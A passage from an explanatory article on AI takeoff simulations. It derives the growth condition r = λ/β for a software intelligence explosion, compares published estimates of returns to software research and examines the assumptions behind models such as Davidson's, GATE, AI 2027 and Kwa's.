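# Which assumptions drive results in AI takeoff simulations

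## What an AI takeoff simulation contains

An AI takeoff simulation is a computer model of how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, though modellers define its start and end differently. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. Other writers measure from human-level AI to superintelligence, so two people who expect the same events can report different takeoff speeds.

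### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Recent models break his argument into steps. A company runs copies of its AI system on its stock of computer chips, and the copies do research by writing code, proposing experiments and reading the results. Modellers call this work cognitive labour, whether people or AI systems do it. The research produces better software, meaning algorithms that need less computing for the same performance. The same chips can then run more copies or train a more capable system, which increases the supply of cognitive labour and leads to further improvements.

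If this loop alone keeps accelerating AI progress, with no new chips added to the stock of computing power, the result is a software intelligence explosion. A weak version of the loop is already running, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows by citing AI companies' own reports that AI speeds up their research. It remains uncertain whether the loop can become strong enough to sustain itself.

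Most of the models track progress using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Physical compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single step of arithmetic. To illustrate the effect of software, Davidson suggests that one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economic model of the same name from the research institute Epoch AI, collects measurements showing that the computing needed to reach a given benchmark score has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months. This means that software improvements alone multiply effective compute by about 1.7 to 2.5 each year.

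Better hardware and better software both raise effective compute. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and, on Epoch AI's figures, delivers around 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. A new chip that doubled this figure would benefit a company only as it bought new chips, whereas an algorithm twice as efficient would double the effective compute of every chip already in the data centre as soon as the company adopted it. This is why so much of the modelling concentrates on software.

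### The standard equation

To turn the loop into numbers a modeller needs a rule that links research to progress. Nearly everyone borrows it from growth economics, where Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how a whole economy's technology improves:

Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI research the symbols mean the following.

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that one unit of computing yields. Ȧ, with the dot, is the speed at which A is rising.
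- R is research input, all the work that goes into improving the software.
- λ (lambda) stands for the loss from people duplicating each other's work. At λ = 1, twice the research input gives twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 it gives only 1.41 times as much.
- β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.
- δ (delta) sets the overall pace, converting research input into progress per month or per year.

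Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A, Ȧ/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If R is constant, every doubling of A divides that growth rate by 2^β. If β = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes one year, the second takes two years and the third takes four.

So a research workforce of constant size gets slower and slower percentage growth. In Jones's economy, technology kept growing exponentially only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept growing too. AI changes this, because AI researchers multiply when the software improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step: if AI systems do all the research, research input is simply the compute they run on, C, times software efficiency, so R = C · A. Putting that into the equation gives

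Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has gone up by λ. Each software improvement now has two opposing effects, adding researchers and using up easy ideas, and the explosion condition is the inequality that determines which effect is stronger. Ord traces this approach back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and later Hans Moravec, who applied it to AI labour speeding up the improvement of chips.

The substitution R = C · A treats all compute as available for running AI researchers, but a real company also needs compute to run the experiments those researchers think up (experiment compute) and to train the next model. It also measures only the quantity of labour. Doubling A gives twice as many equally clever workers, so Ord says the equation describes a "labour explosion" and actual intelligence still has to be modelled. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also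 spend their effort on becoming smarter.

Tadepalli's objection to the same equation is a reason to doubt that lower bound. If a single number R represents all research work, then a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, many copies of a mediocre AI researcher may achieve much less than the equation implies.

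### The main models

Six models come up again and again in this field, and only some of them use the standard equation as written.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) covers the whole economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lays out three linked production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their outputs determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next time step. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) has a similar scope, but an imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Davidson and Tom Houlden's simulation (2025) is much narrower and follows software progress from the point at which AI can do all AI research.

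The AI 2027 models (2025) are the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI system that does any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. *Takeoff Forecast* covers the period from then until superintelligence. It estimates how long human researchers alone would need to reach the next milestone, shortens that time by a multiplier for the help they get from AI, and repeats the calculation for each later milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Model at the end of 2025 as the successor to both forecasts. It uses a single simulation to cover the automation of coding, then the automation of research judgement, and finally superintelligence.

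Tadepalli's task model (2026) splits AI research into many tasks. As AI improves in the model, it can perform a larger share of these tasks and produces more output per unit of compute on those it could already perform.

No AI system has yet taken over AI research and far surpassed human researchers, so modellers have no past takeoff to check their models against. They can compare individual inputs with historical data, but that data comes from years when people did nearly all the research, and the models are meant to predict a period when people no longer do.

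### Four kinds of assumption

AI takeoff simulations have no track record, so a reader has to examine their inputs. It helps to sort these into four kinds, because each is easy to miss in a different place and a different test reveals it.

Parameter values are single numbers, such as a λ of 0.5. Lifland and Jurkovic use one for the current time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They set it to 15 minutes at 80% success, the figure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Many other parameter values in the same models are guesses, and they look the same in the code as the measured ones.

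When modellers are unsure of a number, they can enter a distribution of possible values instead. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer runs the model many times, drawing each input at random from its distribution. The ranges can be very wide. Lifland's central estimate was that an AI system would need a time horizon of 10 years of human work on METR's tasks to count as a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate for the same input was 1.5 months.

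The shape of the distribution also matters. Lifland and Jurkovic mostly use the lognormal, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, so an interval from 1 month to 1,200 years has a median of 10 years. A forecaster who raises the top of the range to express more doubt therefore also raises the central estimate, perhaps without meaning to.

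A modeller must also decide which input values can occur together. One important input in the Full Takeoff Model is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000. But if fully general AI needs only a little more compute than the systems of 2023, the gap cannot be that large. Excluding such impossible combinations from his simulation lowers the median gap to about 10^3.3, or 2,000, even though his underlying estimates have not changed.

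Functional forms are the equations themselves, such as the standard equation. Ord points out that raising A to a power, as that equation does, is a convenient option among many, some of which behave quite differently at high A. The *Timelines Forecast* gives a plainer example. Its time horizon can grow exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Lifland put 45% on each of these and 10% on a slowing trend. More often, a model has only one form, chosen before the first run, and more random draws can't show what a different form would have produced.

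Takeoff simulations also leave things out. Tadepalli holds physical compute constant, reasoning that chips are unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over such short periods, and the AI 2027 takeoff forecast also assumes no growth in training compute. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE include hardware research, but neither treats training data as an input. Davidson also ignores the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work. Tadepalli omits experiment compute and says his model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of it would prevent an explosion.

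Omissions tend to make the simulated takeoff faster or slower. Leaving out hardware research removes a source of acceleration. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, treats the software loop as only the classic case among three. Leaving out data shortages or deployment delays removes a possible brake. Some modellers correct for omissions by hand. Davidson adjusted his simulated distribution by eye to allow for deployment lags and for sudden jumps that his framework cannot represent, so his published personal forecast combines the simulation's result with his judgement about what the simulation lacks.

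### Four outputs

A takeoff model produces at least four results, and an input that largely determines one can be irrelevant to another.

The most basic question is whether growth accelerates at all. In the equation with R = C · A, this depends only on λ and β, so giving a company ten times as many chips, or making δ ten times as large, doesn't change the answer.

How fast things go is a separate matter, and here δ and C come into their own. Because δ multiplies the whole right-hand side, doubling it has the same effect as running the clock at twice the speed. A takeoff that took two years now takes one, and the curve has the same shape. Doubling the compute multiplies the speed by 2^λ. (This neat separation holds only while compute stays fixed. In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, where investment and chip stocks grow on their own schedule, a faster software loop changes the shape of the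 path as well.)

How far progress goes depends on a ceiling, which the standard equation lacks. When growth accelerates in that equation, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen; the modellers claim that the curve could fit reality well for a while, possibly across many orders of magnitude, before some limit takes over. They then need an extra assumption about where the limit lies, and the early part of the curve contains almost no information about it. Epoch AI builds such limits into GATE for both hardware and software.

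The last output is the calendar year, which usually attracts the most attention. It depends on all of the above plus a starting point. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast, for example, is conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If the coder arrived two years later and nothing else changed, every later milestone would also come two years later, and the takeoff would take the same amount of time. A change in the predicted year for superintelligence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the modellers have changed their minds about takeoff speed.

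In fuller models, the year general AI arrives and the speed of takeoff are linked. The link is strong in Davidson's model: if general AI is easy to develop, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is shorter. One reason is that the distance from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% cannot exceed the whole distance from today's systems to general AI. The other is that if general AI comes early, companies will still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips on their largest training runs, so they can cross much of the remaining distance just by buying more.

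## Reducing a simulation to the condition for an explosion

Without running a model, a reader can often tell whether its growth accelerates by checking whether it meets the explosion condition. Deriving that condition for the standard equation takes a few lines of algebra.

### From the growth equation to r

Recall the form that the standard equation takes when AI systems do all the research, here on a fixed stock of compute:

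Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only A changes over time on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, the exponent λ − β is positive, so the growth rate keeps rising as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, A drops out and growth is exponential.

Modellers usually write this condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to software research. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At r = 1.2, 1% more research input eventually yields about 1.2% more efficiency. Once AI systems do the research, that efficiency gain also raises research input by about 1.2%, which is more than the initial 1%.

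*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the two researchers need three months and the next four need four and a half. Progress slows because the work required triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the second doubling instead takes 3 papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if each later doubling also takes 50% more papers than the last, efficiency reaches infinity eight months after the start. The value of r is about 0.63 when the work triples with each doubling and about 1.7 when it grows by 50%.

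Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns are not an argument against an explosion without an estimate of how steeply they diminish.

The algebra shows that whether a simulation produces an explosion depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If one modeller chooses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, and another chooses λ = 1 and β = 0.8, both have r = 1.25 and will get an explosion, even though the second modeller's values are twice as large. Modellers therefore can't settle whether an explosion occurs by arguing about λ alone.

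The letter r stands for different quantities in different papers. Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whose threshold is also 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1, while the returns to software research are 1.2.

### How long the doublings take

Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 1, then β = 1/r, and the ratio between one doubling time and the next is

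b = 2^(1/r − 1)

Eth and Davidson's published examples agree with this formula. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. In their explosive example, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, which corresponds to r = 3.

Now suppose that the first doubling takes 6 months. Ten doublings raise software efficiency about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
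|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 5.6 months | 58 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.99 | 1.007 | 6.4 months | 62 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |

Raising r from 0.99 to 1.01 is enough to produce an explosion, but it changes the time needed for a thousandfold gain by less than four months. The time to reach any finite level of software changes smoothly with r, including at r = 1.

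The date at which the equation reaches infinity varies widely, even among runs that count as explosions. It is 55 months away at r = 1.2 and about 73 years away at r = 1.01. If a modeller reports that half of all simulated runs explode, that half may include runs nobody would notice as explosions within a working lifetime, and the half that doesn't explode may include some very fast runs.

Eth and Davidson give an example of fast progress without an explosion. If software efficiency first doubles in one month and r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together raise efficiency roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They think this may be close to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from better hardware and higher spending, and it would come when the systems were already very capable.

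These doubling times also depend on λ, which can't be determined from r alone. For λ below 1, the formula becomes b = 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which brings b closer to 1. With λ = 0.5, ten doublings take 47 months at r = 1.2 and 91 months at r = 0.8, compared with 38 and 148 in the table. Estimating the speed of a takeoff therefore requires r, λ and the length of the first doubling.

### What drops out of the condition

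This simple condition depends on holding other things fixed, most importantly compute. If the company's compute doubles every year in the table's slow case (r = 0.8, with the same initial speed and λ = 1), the ten doublings take 39 months instead of 148. That is almost exactly as fast as r = 1.2 on fixed compute, which does produce a software intelligence explosion. The company with r = 0.8 never has one, because its growth speeds up for a few years and then levels off towards four doublings of software efficiency a year. In the long run, its software grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as its compute.

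The reduction also omits start-up effects. The substitution R = C · A excludes human researchers, who will still be doing much of the work when the loop begins. A simple way to include them is to add the two kinds of labour, R = H + C · A, where H is a fixed human staff. While people do most of the research, better software adds little to the total, and growth on fixed compute slows. It accelerates only once AI systems supply more than 1/r of all research labour, which is 83% at r = 1.2. A modeller who stopped the simulation when AI labour made up 70% of the total would see slowing progress and might wrongly conclude that no explosion was coming.

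Tadepalli deals with this problem by defining an explosion by what eventually happens to the growth rate as the technology improves. This definition separates lasting acceleration from a temporary rise, but the condition may describe a stage that the simulation reaches late or never.

Full automation brings another start-up effect. The AI workforce could be far larger than the human one it replaces, and Eth and Davidson's ballpark guess is that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. That speed-up could matter more in the first year than any plausible difference in r, but the condition does not include it. The condition also does not include a ceiling or a calendar date.

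In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions the treatment of λ. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor however many there already are, so enough researchers could achieve any speed. Trammell finds this implausible because, for example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has similar sequential steps, because parts of each training run must wait for earlier parts.

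In Trammell's model, useful research input is the smaller of the labour available and the amount that current methods of dividing and recombining work can absorb. Suppose the amount they can absorb rises in proportion to A^φ as software improves. If φ is at least 1, this limit keeps up with the AI workforce and the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If φ is below 1, the limit eventually falls below the available labour, the exponent in the growth rate becomes λφ − β, and an explosion requires φ · r > 1. At r = 1.2, φ must be above 0.83.

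So r above 1 is still necessary, but it may not be sufficient. Trammell doesn't claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI researchers can share code and results more easily than human researchers can, and they could become more intelligent or more varied in their thinking. Almost nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, to find the team size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

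### Several feedback loops

Trammell's objection makes an explosion harder to get, but adding hardware and money to the model makes it easier. AI systems could design better chips, and the income from better AI could pay for more chips and research.

Suppose a simulation has only two feedback loops, software research and chip research, both done by AI labour, and the company can replace its old chips with better ones immediately. AI labour is then proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip quality. If 1% more labour eventually improves software by r% and chips by h%, the labour supply rises by about (r + h)%. Growth accelerates if r + h is above 1. With r = 0.8 and h = 0.4, the two loops together can sustain acceleration, though neither could alone. A modeller who leaves out chip research has in effect set h to zero.

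*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for explosive growth in a whole economy. Its model contains a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Automating research strengthens this technological feedback, and also an economic feedback in which higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive when the two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

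They also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years, meaning the model's output went to infinity. Small contributions from other sectors can have such a large effect if software research is already close to the threshold by itself. The six-year figure also depends on starting values and growth trends that aren't part of the condition, so it rests on more assumptions than the yes-or-no result.

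Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Bottlenecks arise because tasks that AI systems can't yet do can hold back the rest. The disagreement is then about the speed of automation, which can be at least partly measured.

Estimating the economy-wide condition from data is harder than deriving it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists that estimate as an open problem, along with measuring the returns to research when inputs and outputs are no longer growing at steady rates, as would be the case during a takeoff. For now, people who want odds have to rely on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Its reasons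 are qualitative, though they draw on then-unpublished mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

### Deriving the condition for any model

The same steps work for most takeoff simulations, including those with more complicated equations.

1. Hold constant every input that the modeller supplies from outside, such as the compute schedule, the number of human researchers and the research budget.
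2. Find each place where better AI feeds back into research, and write that quantity in terms of A. In the standard model this is the step R = C · A.
3. Substitute the result into the equation for Ȧ and add up the exponents on A.
4. Compare the total with 1. Growth accelerates if it is higher and slows if it is lower.

Some equations don't reduce to a single power of A. In that case, calculate by what percentage Ȧ rises when A rises by 1%. If the answer is above 1%, growth is accelerating at that point, and the remaining question is whether the answer stays safely above 1% as A increases. (Tadepalli's model yields two requirements when treated this way, because two different things can hold research back.)

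If the code is too complex to analyze algebraically, a reader can hold the outside inputs fixed, run the simulation and time successive doublings of software efficiency. If these take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, the ratio b of each doubling time to the previous one is about 0.89. With λ = 1, the formula r = 1/(1 + log₂ b) then gives r = 1.2. If the ratio drifts during the run, no single value of r describes the simulation.

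### Simplifying a model without solving it

A modeller can also cut a simulation down to a few parameters and still run it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an 8-parameter model that Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours, starting from the AI Futures Model, which has 33. He was particularly bothered that one parameter in the larger model, which governs whether time horizons grow superexponentially, could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

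With A for software efficiency, Kwa's growth equation is

Ȧ = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

Here L is human labour, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do, and α and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the same staff can put ten times as much labour into each one when f reaches 90%, and a hundred times as much at 99%. But with α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour per task speeds up research only about 2.5 times.

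The share f follows an S-curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. A parameter v sets how quickly it rises. Across Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times more effective compute. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Kwa describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses".

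The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). By 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times higher, and software is at least a thousand times more efficient.

The four steps show that those enormous changes happen without a software intelligence explosion. With L and C held fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to A^(−v), so the labour term L/(1−f) grows in proportion to A^v. The exponent on A becomes 1 + αv − β, and the model explodes only if αv is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v at most 0.67, so their product can't exceed about 0.23. The lowest β he allows is 0.3, so no draw can produce an explosion.

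Kwa acknowledges that he chose conservative assumptions and that growth in the model can't be faster than exponential unless the inputs also grow faster than exponentially. He attributes this to the S-curve and to leaving out research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. But the equations would allow an explosion if α or v were large enough or β small enough, so the parameter ranges are also responsible. Without the growth in compute and workforce that Kwa supplies from outside, the software loop would slow down.

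The reduced condition and the full run also differ in which inputs matter most. In the condition, α matters as much as v because only their product counts. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation depends mostly on β and v, while α, the weight given to labour relative to compute, has little effect. Kwa attributes this to labour and compute both growing quickly. α would matter a great deal if compute were frozen.

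Kwa concludes from this and other variations that superhuman AI researchers should arrive before 2036 in every sensible model of this kind, barring a deliberate slowdown or companies running out of ways to improve their systems. His model supports this within its own ranges, where the date falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and diminishing returns are steep. But variations on one model share many assumptions, including rapid growth in compute over the next few years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independently built models. Kwa would have liked to test his version against data from before 2026, but he thinks this probably can't be done because AI systems automated so little AI research before 2025.

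## Setting the returns to software research

A modeller has to pick a value for r, the returns to software research, and in the standard equation that value determines whether the simulation produces explosive growth. Nobody can yet measure r for research done by AI systems, so modellers estimate it from research done by people.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method needs only the growth rates of software efficiency and of research input. In the standard equation, the percentage growth rate of A is δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If that rate has been steady for years, the boost from a growing R must have exactly offset the drag from a growing A. That means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

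r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

These are logarithmic growth rates, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If efficiency and research input both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while input doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

The shortcut can go badly wrong when growth hasn't been steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency, meaning the reduction in computing needed for a given playing strength, grew by 55% a year. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on new versions, which grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the whole equation to the same records, they got 0.825, which is about a third as large and below the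 threshold.

The shortcut fails here because r is defined in terms of *cumulative* research input. Cumulative input grows at the same rate as current input only after a long stretch of steady exponential growth. In a young project, cumulative input grows faster than current input, so dividing by the growth of current input makes r look too high. In the extreme case, a team of constant size still makes some progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in input would give an infinite r.

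The better estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out an r of 1. Developers may also run more tests when chess programming looks promising, which would bias the estimate in an unknown direction. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

### The published estimates

The table below gives the main published values. Tadepalli's comparison is the source of the values for Eth and Davidson and for *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), an article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. The last column shows how long a simulation would take to raise software efficiency about a thousandfold if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. The simulations differ only in r.

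| Source | What the estimate covers | r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several software fields, against growth in research input | none given | 1 to 4 | 15 to 60 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 21 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 34 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess, against tests per day | 0.825 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 127 months |
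| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, against authors publishing on it | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 28 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Data needed for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), against authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 25 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (programs for logic problems), against authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 15 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (a method of optimisation), against authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 48 months |

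The chess range is a 95% interval that Tadepalli calculated from the standard error, and the other ranges from Erdil and colleagues are 90% intervals.

The simulated result depends largely on which field the modeller uses to estimate returns to AI research. A thousandfold gain takes more than ten years if AI research resembles chess programming, with each doubling slower than the last, but less than two years under the language-model figure, with the doublings getting shorter. Most of the ranges include 1, so even after choosing a field, a modeller may not know whether its returns are above or below that threshold. These figures support little beyond Eth and Davidson's conclusion that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

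The language-model estimate is arguably the most relevant, since the simulations are mostly about language models. The highest figure in the table, for SAT solvers, perhaps deserves the least weight. Erdil and colleagues had no detailed record of progress in that field, so they inferred a two-year doubling time from the traditional two-year doubling of hardware and another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They had only a single average growth rate for each of the four fields other than chess, so the results also depend on their starting assumptions.

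The estimates aren't independent, either. Davidson and Houlden say in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, which probably means the same survey. Ho, Whitfill's co-author on the article, also co-wrote that survey. Similar values of r in two papers may therefore come from the same few data points.

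### Training a model or running it

"Software efficiency" can mean the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, or the compute needed to run it. The second matters for the step R = C · A, because it determines how many AI researchers can run on the company's chips. But Eth and Davidson use training efficiency, as do Davidson and Houlden, so they have to assume that the two improve together.

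Tadepalli tries to measure running efficiency. His preferred source uses the prices of openly released models to infer how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding hardware improvements, efficiency rose about 3.2-fold a year. His figure for growth in research staff is roughly 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.36. But the source covers few models over a short period, so he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers efficiency growth to about 2.5-fold a year and r to 1.07.

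Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves also vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, collects estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research input triples every year, the lowest estimate implies an r of 0.37 and the highest an r of 2.1.

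A study by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, then past efficiency gains depended partly on growing compute, and a simulation that freezes compute shouldn't count all of them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which better algorithms stop helping once training compute is the limit. They also give a decent reply, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because their companies kept buying chips. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

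More copies of an AI researcher also may not find proportionally more improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the returns to spending on agents and on people. The agents found some improvements cheaply, then more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If this is typical, doubling the number of copies produces much less than twice as much useful research, and an r that counts every copy in full is too high. However, the curve for the agents comes from a single run.

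### Counting staff, compute or both

The denominator of r causes at least as much trouble. The efficiency of computer vision software doubled every 9 months, compared with every two years for SAT solvers, yet computer vision has the lower r. By Erdil and colleagues' figures, the number of researchers publishing on computer vision grew by nearly 90% a year, compared with about 9% for SAT solvers.

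Who counts as a researcher matters too. For chess one could count the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and it gives a lower r. The data rarely settle which count is right. When Erdil and colleagues looked at productivity across the US economy from 1948 to 2014, they couldn't show with the usual statistical confidence that the number of researchers had any effect on it. (For chess they could show that testing mattered.)

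AI companies have increased their staff two- to threefold a year. If software efficiency triples every year, r is 1.6 if staff doubles each year and 1 if it triples. But the companies' computing power also grew, about as fast as their staff or faster, and the experiments this made possible produced some of the efficiency gains.

A calculation by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows how much depends on dividing up that credit. Before Eth and Davidson's paper appeared, Greenblatt put roughly 50% on a software intelligence explosion being feasible. He meant one that takes effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend, or around five years' worth of algorithmic progress. He worked from these guesses about language-model research:

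- Software efficiency grows 3- to 4-fold a year, say 3.5-fold.
- Research compute grows 4-fold a year.
- Research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, after discounts for less able recruits and for work that people duplicate.
- With a tenth of the compute, researchers would work about 2.5 times slower.

If labour accounts for all the progress, r is ln 3.5 / ln 1.6, or 2.7. But the last guess implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. The combined research input then grows about 2.3-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.5. Only labour grows when compute is fixed, so we multiply r by labour's weight of 0.6 and compare the result, 0.9, with the threshold.

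Greenblatt's original calculation contained a mistake and favoured an explosion. Another participant in the online discussion calculated the corrected figure of 0.9, which Greenblatt accepted. The result is very sensitive to the guess about how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of the compute. If they would work only 2 times slower, the 0.9 becomes 1.17, and if 3 times slower, it becomes 0.72. Greenblatt based that guess on his own judgement and some poll questions.

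### Adding gains in capability

So far r has covered only efficiency. A company that learns to train models twice as efficiently can also use its usual amount of compute to train a more capable model. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson asked how many doublings of running efficiency would be as useful as that gain in capability. He settled on 2, based on small machine learning experiments that suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested about 2.5.

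This adjustment doubles r, taking Davidson's starting estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to 2.8. He then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, and cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing. He made further deductions, including one for the fixed scale of hardware. Davidson and Houlden later used a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gave the returns from efficiency improvements alone in an appendix.

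Greenblatt had assumed that doubling training efficiency was worth about one doubling of labour. Davidson's argument moved him towards two, and using two raises the 0.9 to 1.8. Even the chess estimate would rise to about 1.65 if doubled in the same way. Counting capability can therefore change the result more than the choice of field does, but there is much less evidence for the factor of 2 than there is on efficiency.

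Tadepalli objects to adding capability and efficiency together at all. In his task model, capability (the share of research tasks that AI systems can do) and efficiency each have their own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. If slow efficiency gains are holding research back, rapid capability gains can't make up for them, whereas in Davidson's sum they can. The two accounts are a little closer than they look, because Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as an efficiency gain, while Davidson would count some of it as a capability gain.

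### Measuring the loop as it runs today

Cunningham and colleagues would rather measure the feedback loop than assume that twice the efficiency means twice the research labour. They split it into three quantities and multiply them together:

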